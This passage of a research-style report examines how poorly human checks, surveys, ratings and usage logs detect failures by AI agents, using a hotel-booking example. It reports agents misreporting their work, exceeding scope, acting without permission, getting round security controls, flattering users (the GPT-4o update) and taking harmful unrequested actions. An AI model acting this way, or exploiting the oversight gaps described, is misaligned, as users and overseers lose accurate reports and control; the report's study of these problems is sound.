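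Seeing the results for programs they had already submitted may have had a more lasting effect on participants. They saw these results halfway through, after three tasks. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. Their checks became better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice could also explain some of this improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, even though many had just learned that a program they trusted was wrong.

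Confidence was a similarly poor guide in a larger experiment. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's result. Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 either way. Plain-English explanations did not help overall. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations led to worse judgments than accurate ones, and raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation.

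### Why people accept work that looks reasonable

An agent's trace is weaker evidence of a good result than a person's work process. A colleague who consulted the right sources in a sensible order has probably done the job properly, but a language model can write a plausible account of its steps whether or not it carried them out correctly. If traces look equally sensible for right and wrong answers, reading one makes the user more confident without helping her tell whether the answer is right.

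Success also leads people to check less. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people before their experiment. One had checked an AI system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another became careful again after the system cited an article that did not exist. Users of an agent that rarely fails get few such reminders, so they may be more likely to miss the errors it does make.

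Researchers observed these habits long before language models existed. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how people in aviation and other settings acted on wrong advice from automated systems and overlooked problems that the systems failed to flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls these errors of *commission* and *omission*, respectively. Believing a log that lists an item that is actually missing is an error of commission, while approving a program because no check failed is closer to one of omission. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained over-reliance by how people allocate limited attention.

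The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 people. Participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This suggests judging a trace by how easy it makes the result to check. A link to the hotel's own reservation record would let the traveller compare the name and dates in seconds, whereas a page of reasoning about why the hotel suits her would not help her check the booking. Asking people to decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, but in a hotel search the traveller would have to do most of the work she wanted to hand over.

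### Approving the plan before the agent acts

A user who approves a plan in advance can stop a mistake before it does harm. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. The agent carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, including booking a flight and making a credit card payment. Some participants could edit its plan, some could check and correct each step as it happened, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

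In one task, the agent had to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. Its plan put both trades into a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so the plan left one trade undone. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial. The plan never led to the right result for those who could not edit it, yet 80% to 89% of them trusted it. Among those who could edit it, only 10% to 13% ended up with both trades.

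Editing also damaged plans that had been correct. The plan for setting an alarm needed no changes, but with editing the task's success rate fell from 95% to 75%, or from 89% to 82% when people checked each step.

Checking individual steps clearly helped in one task, a trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. These checks raised the success rate from 6% to 23% when people could not edit the plan, and from 3% to 22% when they could.

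| | Original plan | Plan open to editing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts without step checks | 54% | 47% |
| User checks each step | 53% | 56% |

These success rates cover all six tasks, and the differences are not statistically significant. Involvement also made the work more demanding for participants. The study's measure of misplaced trust is somewhat harsh because it counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. For example, the flawed plan for the credit card payment still produced the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs. The currency trades are better evidence because the plan for them always failed.

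Current agents write better plans than GPT-3.5 did, so users have fewer errors to correct and more chances to make a good plan worse. Even a perfect plan is limited evidence that the result will be good. "Search for hotels under €150 near the conference centre and book the best one" describes both a search that finds the €112 room and one that misses it. Reviewing the plan is more useful for judging the agent's methods. If the plan included claiming a corporate discount, the traveller could remove that step before anyone made a false claim in her name.

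### Where human review does catch mistakes

People found about half of the wrong answers in the final Magentic-UI study. Professionals who depend on an agent's work may check it in ways that a short experiment does not capture.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits on what an agent could do, drafted plans with it, and divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched it work, but they reviewed the result. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how the code worked. The developers described real mistakes they had caught, such as references to nonexistent parts of a program.

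Developers in the same interviews described several shortcuts that the experiments give reason to distrust. Some assumed that an agent had followed its plan, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the agent's summary, and some trusted the agent most on subjects they knew little about. One read every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, found that it "looked legit", and released it. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although models often share the same errors. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure results, so the interviews show that review catches some errors but not what share.

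In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three real X-ray experiments, and nobody planted any errors. Records show that the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. These are rough estimates for one setting, and the true shares may be lower because the records leave out errors that nobody noticed.

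Even so, the person added an ability the agents lacked, which was seeing when a result made no physical sense. The agents often diagnosed problems by reading code and logs. Of the errors that agents did not catch themselves, the person often caught about as many as the lead agent did. A traveller who knows her own plans may similarly notice at a glance that a hotel is on the wrong side of the river for a dinner she never mentioned to the agent.

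### From the laboratory to an ordinary booking

People probably check an agent's work less in everyday life than in these experiments. Participants knew that their task was to judge it, and in the *HANSEL* study a researcher was present throughout. Several people in the Magentic-UI studies doubted that they would make the same effort outside the study, and one said that they "can shut [their] brain off" when using such systems. Most of the web-agent participants also knew more about technology than the average customer.

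Other differences could work in the opposite direction. Nobody in the final Magentic-UI study was going to spend money based on the answers. One of the programmers said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. A user also knows her own wishes better than a participant who has to imagine being someone else.

A user's approval is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how she reached it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that when a system records only whether a reviewer accepted or rejected the work, a careful approval looks the same as one given without checking the work.

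The experiments also contained far more errors than a good agent would make. In the final Magentic-UI study, half the answers were wrong. With the original trace, participants recognized 13 of 24 wrong answers and rejected two of 24 right ones. Suppose people judged 1,000 tasks equally well, but the agent was wrong in only 100 of them. They would catch about 54 errors and miss 46, so about 5% of the work they accepted would be wrong, compared with 10% if they accepted everything. They would also reject about 75 correct results, more than the errors they caught. At the study's average of nearly four minutes per judgment, each error caught would take about 70 minutes of checking.

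## What users say about delegated work

Participants in those experiments checked tasks that researchers had chosen. In surveys, people can instead describe which of their own tasks they would hand to an agent, what checks they want, and what has gone wrong.

### Which tasks people would hand over

An early study, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019), collected about 1,000 survey answers from Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person considered one of 100 tasks and chose one of four arrangements: no AI, a person leading with help from AI, AI leading with help from a person, or AI alone. People most often wanted a person to lead. No task had an average answer closest to AI alone, but these averages are rough because each of the survey's two versions had only about five answers per task.

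Among people who imagined doing the task themselves, willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with the belief that the AI could do the task reliably (0.52), followed by the belief that it would protect their interests (0.48). A user who sees only a confirmation has little chance to check whether the agent protected their interests, so people may keep delegating to one that doesn't.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each participant considered one task from each of nine areas of life and said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), answers averaged 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Participants chose the entire task in 15% of all answers and in 21% of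 those about travel.

People who trusted the agent more again tended to want it to do more. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference to how much they wanted it to do once the researchers accounted for trust and other factors. But that concern was fairly high for some tasks, so a user's decision to delegate is poor evidence that she accepts whatever the agent does with her data.

### What checks they want

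Wheeler and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words how the AI should do the task. In 48% of 2,156 usable answers, people wanted it to act for them or produce the finished work. Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or decide, and 3.3% asked for sources, reasons or confirmation. One person in the last group wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and show proof that it had done so.

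Many more people say they want checks on an AI agent when the questionnaire mentions them. In surveys for the logistics company Radial, reported by Chain Store Age, 53% of consumers would require an agent to get their approval before any purchase, and 39% would need to be able to review or cancel without penalty. In Britain, YouGov found in December 2025 that 72% would never trust AI to act for them unless they approved each action. These surveys asked different people about different things, but part of the gap probably arises because people agree with safeguards they would not have thought of themselves.

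Small changes in the question also affect the answers. According to Practical Ecommerce, the research firm Ipsos asked 1,500 American adults in February 2026 whether they would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval. Of those born between 1997 and 2012, 27% would, compared with 4% of Generation X and the younger baby boomers. Gartner's *Survey Finds Consumers Want AI Shopping Help, But Not AI Purchase Decisions* (2026) reports a poll of 322 Americans in which the share willing to let AI make purchase decisions was highest for cheap goods such as household supplies, at 11%. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a poll for the advertising agency Croud in which 69% would let AI buy something without their approval of the individual transaction.

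One person could give all of these answers. Someone who has software reorder the same washing powder every month lets it buy without approving each purchase, but doesn't let it choose the product. The Lyon booking involves a choice among hotels, so the Ipsos question is closer to it than Croud's.

Regular users of AI are more willing to delegate to it. In June 2026, YouGov found that 28% of Americans would let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, compared with 52% of those who used AI at least daily. Good experiences could explain this, or people who trust AI may use it more.

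Users who are willing to delegate to AI may be misinformed about their protections. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 people for Britain's financial regulator in April 2026, compared regular AI users who trusted AI to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them with those who did not. In the trusting group, 51% were likely to use an AI that managed money autonomously, compared with 21% of the sceptics. The trusting users were also more likely (39% against 18%) to believe, wrongly, that they could complain formally about bad investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot.

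### Failures that users described on Reddit

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They looked for *delegation failures*, in which an agent violates its user's expectations about how to carry out the task. An agent can fail in this sense and still produce the right result. Being unable to solve a problem does not by itself count as a delegation failure.

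The researchers read posts to list the kinds of failure users described, then used a language model to look for kinds they had missed. The final list had 23 kinds. The model then sorted the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Two of the researchers also labelled 95 posts to check the model's work. About 95% of the model's labels were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures the researchers found, so the true number of posts describing failures is probably higher.

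A user who sees only the result can easily miss several of the 23 kinds. The examples below come from short scenarios that a language model wrote for a later survey, based on the posts.

| Kind of failure | What the agent does | Share of the 6,623 failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported actions | Gives an account of its work that does not match what it did | 10.3% | Reports updating three files that are unchanged |
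| Exceeded scope | Takes on work beyond what the user requested or authorized | 7.5% | Edits another project after being told to stay in one folder |
| Acting without asking | Takes a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without seeking permission | 4.2% | Sends code to a shared server before the user has seen it |
| Exposed information | Discloses data beyond the people or tools entitled to it | 2.5% | Includes a stranger's address in the text of a scanned contract |
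| Bypassed safeguards | Disables or gets round a security control | 1.3% | Gives itself permission to change a protected file |

The first kind of problem includes false successes and wrong accounts of how the agent did the work. The traveller could run into the first three kinds of problem and still get the room she wanted. For example, her agent might say it had told the hotel about her late arrival when it had not, cancel a dinner reservation that seemed to clash with her train, or accept a non-refundable rate without asking her.

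The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that agents kept running without making progress. It may rank first partly because users easily notice a stalled screen or a used-up allowance. Most of the communities also focus on programming or building AI systems, and people tend to post about what annoys them. Mittal and colleagues therefore use the posts to identify kinds of failure, not to estimate how often they happen.

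### What 73 users remembered and recognized

The researchers surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026 to estimate how many people had encountered each kind of delegation failure. Nearly half were software engineers and about a third were researchers. The survey first asked them to recall a task an agent had done for them and say whether anything had gone wrong. Thirty-six described a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds.

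Each participant then read a definition and a scenario for five of the 23 kinds of failure, and said whether each had ever happened to them. They said yes in 187 of 365 cases, and every kind had happened to at least one person. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across the 23 kinds, how often people recalled a failure was almost uncorrelated with how often they recognized it (correlation −0.06).

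The opening question asked about one occasion, so even someone who remembered ten failures would probably describe only the most striking. The low correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people had bad memories. The 36 accounts were also spread over so many kinds of failure that the ranking could have changed if a few people had chosen different ones to describe. Still, the result shows that a company can't learn which failures are common by asking customers whether anything went wrong.

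Recognition is also an imperfect measure. A detailed scenario may persuade people that a vaguely similar event was the same thing, and nobody compared the answers with records of what the agents had done. More importantly, a scenario can only remind people of failures they noticed at the time.

The survey may have ranked some kinds of failure in the wrong order, because users can report only the failures they notice. Suppose one kind has happened to 20% of users and 90% of them noticed, while another has happened to 60% and 10% of them noticed. Even if everyone remembers perfectly, 18% will report the first kind and 6% the second. In the survey, participants more often reported having experienced the kinds they rated easy to notice (a correlation of 0.46). Only one of 14 reported having had information exposed, which could mean that this is rare or that users rarely find out.

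### Why the worst failures seem hardest to notice

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it was to notice, both from 1 to 5. The kinds of failure they rated as more serious on average tended to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and noticeability. Failures considered both serious and hard to notice included misreported actions, acting without asking and bypassed safeguards.

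This finding is based on people's perceptions of how easy failures are to notice, whereas in the experiments on checking agents' work, researchers planted failures and counted who found them. People who had experienced a failure could rate it only because they had noticed it, and the others had to imagine how easy it would be to notice. The correlation also compares averages for 23 kinds of failure, so it does not show that the more serious of two failures of the same kind, such as two misreported actions, is harder to detect.

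Familiarity may account for part of the pattern. People who had experienced a failure rated it less serious, and generally easier to notice, than people who had not. A type of failure that many participants had experienced would therefore tend to score lower on severity and higher on noticeability, even if familiarity were the only difference. People may also consider a failure serious because they think they would miss it.

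Severity ratings do not measure how much extra work a failure causes the user. One participant threw away an agent's out-of-scope changes, redid the work by hand, and from then on always checked what had changed instead of trusting the agent's summary. This participant still rated the failure "slightly serious" and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

Mittal and colleagues also searched the literature and found that the kinds of failure more participants had experienced tended to get less attention from researchers (a correlation of −0.46). Only 20 of the 214 papers, benchmarks, workshops and similar items they found both dealt with agents acting for a user and judged them by that user's expectations. Most work on misreporting, for instance, scores a model's answers outside any delegated task.

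### Regret about work done well

A user may accept that an agent did the work competently but regret that it acted without permission. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this *delegation regret* in *Assistant or Actor?*. They observed it among 20 computer science students who used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated it from 1 to 5 on several points.

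| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit as coursework | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected in their comments that the agent sent the email without showing it to them first, though most considered the text adequate or good. Submitting the wrong coursework could have done more harm, but the agent only gave advice on that task, and the students could check it before they acted. An email reaches another person and can't be recalled. The email was the only task with both features, so the study cannot separate their effects.

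The students had more or less given the agent permission, since the task was to "draft and send" an email. One admitted telling the agent to send it but still expected to review it first. So they regretted not seeing a preview, which their instructions did not mention. An evaluator who compared the agent's actions with the literal request would find nothing wrong.

A rating of the result would not reveal the problem either. Suppose two students each give the email four stars, one because the wording is stiff and the other because the agent sent it before the student had seen it. The developer gets the same score from both and may try to improve the agent's prose. If the form covers only the email's quality, the second student should give it five stars. The average success rating of 3.70 is ambiguous in the same way, because it doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from the text and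 how much from the sending. A separate question about permission, like the one in the last column, distinguishes the two complaints.

The size of the effect is uncertain because everyone did the tasks in the same order, the email went to a test account, and another agent might have shown a draft. However, the schedule task suggests that regret isn't limited to irreversible steps. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without being asked, even though they generally found the schedule useful.

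They could object to the file because they had found it, just as all 20 knew that the email had gone. The traveller cannot regret a false claim to a corporate discount or report missing a €112 room if she never hears of either. In Project Deal, people were about equally satisfied with the stronger and the weaker agent.

The user can still say what she would have wanted, and nobody else has better evidence of that. In a survey, researchers could describe the false discount to her, including the €27 a night it would save, and ask whether she would accept it. Her answer would show what her interest requires, even if her own agent had never used a false discount. To learn whether it had, someone would need to check what the agent told the hotel.

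## Usage data and ratings from agents in service

Surveys depend on what people remember and choose to mention. A company that runs an agent also has records of what its users did with the results, including what they rated, changed, complained about or asked for again. These records cover real tasks and far more people than a survey could reach. The table shows how seven common signals would work for the traveller's booking agent.

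| Signal | Failures it registers | Failures it misses | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A confused or obviously wrong report | A false report that she believes, or the €112 room she never heard of | Within minutes, usually before the stay |
| Edits and reversals | Wrong dates or a clumsy draft, if she spots them | Mistakes in an email the agent has already sent | Minutes to days |
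| Repeat requests | A task that visibly failed | A failure she fixes herself or takes to another company | Minutes to days |
| Complaints | A loss large enough to be worth writing about | Small losses, and failures she blames on the hotel | Often after the stay |
| Refunds | A double booking or an unexpected charge | Harm that nobody refunds, such as shared personal data | Days to months |
| Continued use | Failures bad enough to drive her away | Failures by an agent she finds useful overall | Weeks to months |
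| Silence | None | Any failure she doesn't report | Whenever the company decides to stop waiting |

Several of these signals are also ambiguous. A traveller who changes her booking may be correcting the agent's mistake, or she may have new plans. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. They evidently find it useful, but that figure doesn't show how often its code contains a defect they haven't found.

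### The few users who give a rating

Most users never press a rating button. *Reading Between the Lines*, a 2025 paper on a coding assistant for professional developers, found that users gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 of the assistant's replies (0.6%), in about 2% of conversations.

Customer-service surveys collect ratings for a somewhat larger share of conversations. Intercom, which sells customer-service software and an AI agent called Fin, published figures for its clients in *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT*. The clients sent a survey after 39% of conversations, and 21% of the customers surveyed answered, so only 8% of conversations received a rating.

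Intercom's alternative is a language model that scores every conversation from 1 to 5. The company compared these scores with survey answers at 53 clients. Among conversations handled by human staff, those with a survey answer scored 13% higher than those without, which suggests that satisfied customers are more likely to respond. Conversations handled by Fin showed no sign of this bias, but the model consistently rated Fin more highly than the customers did.

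Intercom's explanation is that people judge chatbots too harshly. The model may instead overrate confident wording, as LLM judges did in the customer-service benchmarks. To validate the score, Intercom asked experienced support staff to rate 2,000 conversations, and the model's ratings largely matched theirs. But the staff read the same transcripts as the model, so if Fin told a customer that a refund was on its way, neither could tell whether the money had arrived.

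### Estimating satisfaction from behaviour

Because ratings are rare, researchers have tried to infer satisfaction from how people behave during a session, but the same behaviour can have opposite meanings. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), users of a coding agent running on GPT-5 sent 32% fewer messages per session and 16% fewer batches of code to their shared project. The researchers conclude that people were giving up. Shorter sessions could also mean that GPT-5 needed less correction, but this is less likely because users' ratings significantly favoured agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.

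A service called Agent Arena makes such comparisons fairer by randomly assigning different versions of an agent's components to live sessions. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) reports that the service separately records whether users confirm that a task is done, whether they praise or complain, and how much effort they spend correcting the agent. Because assignment is random, a difference in these signals is unlikely to come from one version getting easier tasks or more patient users. But a version that hides its failures well would also receive more confirmations.

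A similar problem affects searches for failures among low-scoring sessions. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, 87.5% of sessions had an estimated success rating of at least 50. The researchers read the 50 lowest-rated sessions, which scored from 2 to 15. Most often, the user had interrupted the agent before it produced anything useful, or the agent had done something unrelated to the request. Both failures are easy to see in a transcript, unlike a program that runs but ignores refunds.

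Language models are not a reliable substitute for asking users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four LLM judges could predict if people would like particular features of personalized research reports. None did better than always guessing the more common answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models that received users' feedback fixed 9% to 32% more cases than models without it, yet LLM judges often preferred the versions written without feedback, so a judge may miss the information in users' comments even after a model has acted on it.

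Even an accurate estimate of satisfaction would not measure success. *GAUGE* compared the two for 25 customer-service agents, and every agent scored higher on satisfaction than on success. In another test, the researchers deliberately weakened an agent. Among the degraded versions, human raters gave their highest score, 4.6 out of 7, to a conversation that broke off before the task was finished.

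### A customer who leaves without replying

Intercom charges its clients $0.99 when its AI agent Fin resolves a conversation, so it needs a rule for customers who say nothing. Under its billing terms, clients pay the same for a *confirmed* resolution, where the customer responds to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks", and an *assumed* one, where the customer leaves without asking for more help.

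If a customer asks why her refund hasn't arrived and Fin replies that refunds take up to ten days, the charge depends on what she does next.

| What the customer does | How Intercom classifies it | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks Fin | Confirmed resolution | $0.99 |
| Closes the window, satisfied | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Closes the window, annoyed, and phones her bank | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
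| Asks for a person, and Fin passes her on | Escalation | None |
| Doesn't answer a clarifying question, if Fin asked one instead of replying | Abandoned conversation | None |

Intercom says it charges for a frustrated customer who simply leaves. Fin normally hands the conversation to a person if it detects frustration, and Intercom doesn't charge for that. But if a customer asks for a person, the client has set Fin to collect information first, and the customer stops responding, the conversation still counts as resolved.

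Elsewhere, Intercom uses a stricter definition. Its *Autonomous Resolution* describes a completed request in which, among other things, the agent "confirms resolution with the customer," so a customer's silence would not be enough.

The reported resolution rate can be much higher than the true one. Suppose Fin answers 1,000 customers, of whom 200 thank it, 500 leave without replying and 300 ask for a person. Intercom reports a resolution rate of 70% and charges $693. If everyone who thanked Fin got the help they needed, the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how many of the 500 did too, but the charge would be the same.

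Intercom removes the charge for a resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. But evidueMaker (2026) pointed out on the company's forum, in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, that this misses customers who email, phone or start a new chat. evidueMaker, who was considering building a product to audit resolutions, asked whether such returns followed 2% or 20% of resolutions. Nobody gave a rate, and Intercom does not appear to publish one.

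Clients can now measure for themselves how often customers open a new conversation soon after a resolution. Osmundsen (2026), in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, asked Intercom for such a report, and the company marked the request as released in June 2026. Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* defines the *recontact rate* as the share of all conversations that a customer began within 24 hours of an earlier resolution, with other versions for 48 and 72 hours.

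This definition can make the problem look smaller than it is. Suppose a client has 1,000 conversations in a month, 600 end in a resolution, and 60 of the customers in those 600 return within a day. This definition gives a recontact rate of 6%, but customers returned within a day after 10% of the resolutions. But some of the 60 may have come back about something else. A customer who was told to wait ten days for a refund would probably return too late to be counted under any of the three versions.

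### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that gave user ratings more influence over the model. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI gave more detail a few days later in a second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the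 increase in flattery came from that data.

Before the release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about its tone and style. OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery, and the company decided to trust the positive results from users.

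The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it relied partly on the same kind of rating used in training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will probably do well in a test that counts those ratings.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release, through early usage data and other signals, including user feedback. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback probably contributed to the problem and also helped expose it. Users could see the flattery in the replies and compare them with the previous week's, but they would have no such clue if a booking agent began to search fewer sites.

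OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some models before release.

### Ratings of advice that users later regretted

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's largest study of conversations in which an AI system may distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues call this *disempowerment*. Distorted actions are the type closest to delegated work. For example, a user asks Claude to write a message to a partner, sends it unchanged and later feels that it did not express what they wanted to say.

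The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. No researcher read users' conversations without permission. According to Anthropic's summary, the potential for distortion was severe in about one in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions.

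The model also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. It found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the whole sample. Large usage studies are well suited to finding such rare events, since someone who read 1,000 random conversations would have an 84% chance of finding none.

To see how users rated these exchanges, Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or down. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

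| What may have been distorted | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that the distortion had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The middle column fits the pattern in the shopping experiment with hindsight ratings, where people were pleased with a chatbot until they learned what they had bought. Unlike in that experiment, no user here rated the same exchange both before and after acting on it, so the columns compare different conversations. Part of the difference between the columns also comes from the method, because the model often identified distorted actions and value judgments by the user's expressions of regret, and people who have just written that they regret something are unlikely to press thumbs up.

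People who had adopted a false belief still gave high ratings, even when they had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. Most showed no regret. They didn't know that anything had gone wrong, so a company that relied on their ratings would miss the problem.

The study has other weaknesses. In tests, the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time, but many could still have been off by one level. Users who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The study could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably minimums. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common among the rated ones during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the people who left ratings had changed.

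### Approvals and interruptions

Users of a coding agent also leave records when they approve its actions or stop it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude Code sessions to study both. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, this rose to more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

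Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step but keep watching and intervene when necessary. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing than others to trust the agent from the start, and may give it harder tasks that need more correction. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

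An interruption shows that someone was paying attention, but an approval may not. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and the company replaced these requests with an automatic check as the default on most plans. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% rejected a planted dangerous command.

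The autonomy study also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none. The 0.8% can understate the risk to a user, because a task can take many actions. If a typical task takes 50 actions and no more than one is irreversible, 0.8% of actions could mean an irreversible step in 40% of tasks.

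Anthropic's results come only from its own products, and Claude Code is used overwhelmingly for software, which is easier to test than a hotel booking. Outsiders also have a limited ability to check the results. In a pilot that gave independent researchers access to usage data, Anthropic provided only aggregated results to protect users' privacy.

### Failures that came to light later

Reviews of past conversations have revealed some failures that produced no bad rating. In evidueMaker's forum thread, an Intercom client with about 2,000 conversations a month described several audits. The audits typically found a handful of conversations that Fin had counted as resolved although the customer was still struggling. Some of these customers had come back through another channel and immediately asked for a person. The client mostly blamed the customers and thought that Fin had almost always given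 a good answer, but the customers might have disagreed.

In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, another client, bosbeest, described staff correcting a wrong answer from Fin before the customer could ask for a person. Intercom still charged for a resolution, so the billing record showed a success even though the client knew the answer was wrong. The company later said at an event that a reply from staff would cancel the charge, but withdrew that statement when bosbeest raised the subject again in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*.

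Later reviews have also found harmful actions by coding agents. For its August 2026 report, Anthropic had a model reread sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to share their data. Among the sessions in which the user had approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure is not an estimate of how common such actions are overall, because it covers only sessions already flagged as suspicious.

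Rereading conversations would not be enough to catch an agent that falsely reported a refund. In the same forum thread, Yusef Syed suggested comparing Fin's messages with the payment system and flagging every case where Fin promised a refund but the record didn't change. Another member proposed matching customers across email, phone and chat for three and seven days after each resolution, then reading a sample to see who had returned with the same problem. Neither reported results.

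### When complaints fall but failures rise

Usage data can show that complaints doubled after an update, or that a problem affects one user in 5,000, but not how many users had a problem and never noticed. A booking company that receives 1,000 complaints may have had 2,000 failures or 20,000, and its log would look the same in either case.

Unnoticed failures can also distort trends. Suppose an old agent fails on 4% of bookings, and users notice and complain about half of those failures, so complaints follow 2% of bookings. A new agent fails on 5%, but its reports are so convincing that users notice only a fifth of the failures. Complaints fall to 1%, and the company would probably conclude that the new agent is better. The document-editing tests give some reason to expect this in practice, since the stronger models' errors tended to be harder to spot. Assigning users to the two agents at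 random would not correct the mistake, because users of the new agent would still notice fewer of its failures.

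## Audit trails and what they can prove

A booking company cannot tell from a fall in complaints whether its agent fails less often or hides its failures better. To settle what happened in one booking, someone needs an *audit trail*, a record of authorizations and actions that a third party can check later.

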